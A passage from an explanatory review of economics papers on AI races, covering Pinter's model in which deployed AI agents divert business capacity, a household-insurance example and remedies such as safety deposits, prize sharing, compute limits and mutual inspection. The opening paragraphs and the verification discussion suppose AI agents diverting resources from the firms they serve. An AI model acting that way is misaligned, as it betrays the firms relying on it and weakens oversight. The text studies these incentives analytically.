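The same economy may also have more than one stable outcome. In one of Pinter's illustrations, agents divert about 3 percent or about 87 percent of capacity, depending on what they expect others to do. The chance of disaster is about 14 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second. The condition that rules out this kind of trap becomes harder to meet as AI capacity grows.

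These numbers only illustrate how the model works. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central answers produced a single outcome with fairly little diversion, but AI models are a questionable source for estimates of how badly AI will behave. The disaster in the model destroys output rather than humanity, so the study is a better guide to firms' incentives than to the size of existential risk.

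### People who cannot insure themselves

A planner could share out the gains from AI, but competing firms have no reason to. *Hedging the Singularity* gives a numerical example of a household that cannot buy shares in private AI companies. In the example, AI raises total output by half. The household has a 70 percent chance of more than doubling its consumption and a 30 percent chance that most of the gains go to the companies' owners and its own consumption falls by a quarter. It would still give up 1 percent of its consumption permanently to block AI.

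AI agents wrote most of this paper, and according to its human-written preface, the result about blocking AI holds only without extinction risk. The household in the example blocks AI even without that risk, but the example assumes a curvature (θ) of 10, far above the values of 1 to 3 in Jones's models. With the example's odds, the household would welcome AI at any curvature up to about 5. At a curvature of 2, it would object only if the bad outcome cut its consumption by more than about 55 percent. Opposing AI can be rational, but moderately risk-averse people would have to fear a very large loss.

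Growth could make compensating them much cheaper. In another example, AI multiplies output by ten but halves the household's consumption. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners' income would leave the household with three and a half times its original consumption, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the revenue. This only works if the government can tax the owners, which it might not be able to do if they lived in a rival country.

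### Comparing the remedies

Some proposed remedies make going first less attractive, others make coming second less frightening, and others change the number of competitors or their resources.

Tan's first proposal is a deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed AGI without independent safety certification. He calculates that the deposit should be twice the loss each country would suffer, or 2,000 in the example, and admits that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe. However, in his formula the developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If the developer lost it for any uncertified deployment, as his description suggests, a deposit of 200 would have the same effect. A smaller penalty would still help, but a country might willingly pay it to dominate the world.

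Sharing the prize deals with that temptation directly. In Tan's example, developers would wait for the planner's threshold if the loser received about 45 percent of the value of a safe AGI. In the two-country race at today's income, one project with equally shared gains would give each country 6.23, more than each gets if both hold back. But the winner might refuse to share once it was powerful enough to refuse, so an agreement would have to give the other side some leverage over the project before it succeeded.

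Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues look at mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project. Mergers reduce the pressure to hurry, but under Polborn's earlier assumptions two rivals are enough to create the danger. Limits on computing power would reduce the chance of doom in a crowded market but could increase it in a small one. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors while giving more support to those that remain.

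If one firm commits to going slowly and its rivals believe it, this can lead them to slow down too. This may explain why AI companies ask for regulation while investing heavily, since common rules would let them be more careful without falling behind. A public project that put safety first could also lead private firms to slow down.

For AI that misbehaves in ordinary businesses, Pinter considers spending on verification, which makes agents less inclined to divert capacity. When all firms spend more on it, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the benefit. Society gains more by shifting a little money from AI capacity (a) to verification (m) than by raising verification spending alone.

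Countries can also inspect each other's laboratories and computing centres. Tan expects inspections to make a race less intense while both sides are far from AGI, because neither has to fear a surprise. Near the end, they could make it more intense if a country learned that its rival was about to win.

Wealth also affects how useful inspection is. In the two-country example, at today's income, each country gains by going ahead even if it is certain the other is holding back, so inspection alone would achieve nothing. Once both are ten times richer, each wants to hold back as long as the other does, so reliable inspection could be enough to prevent the race.
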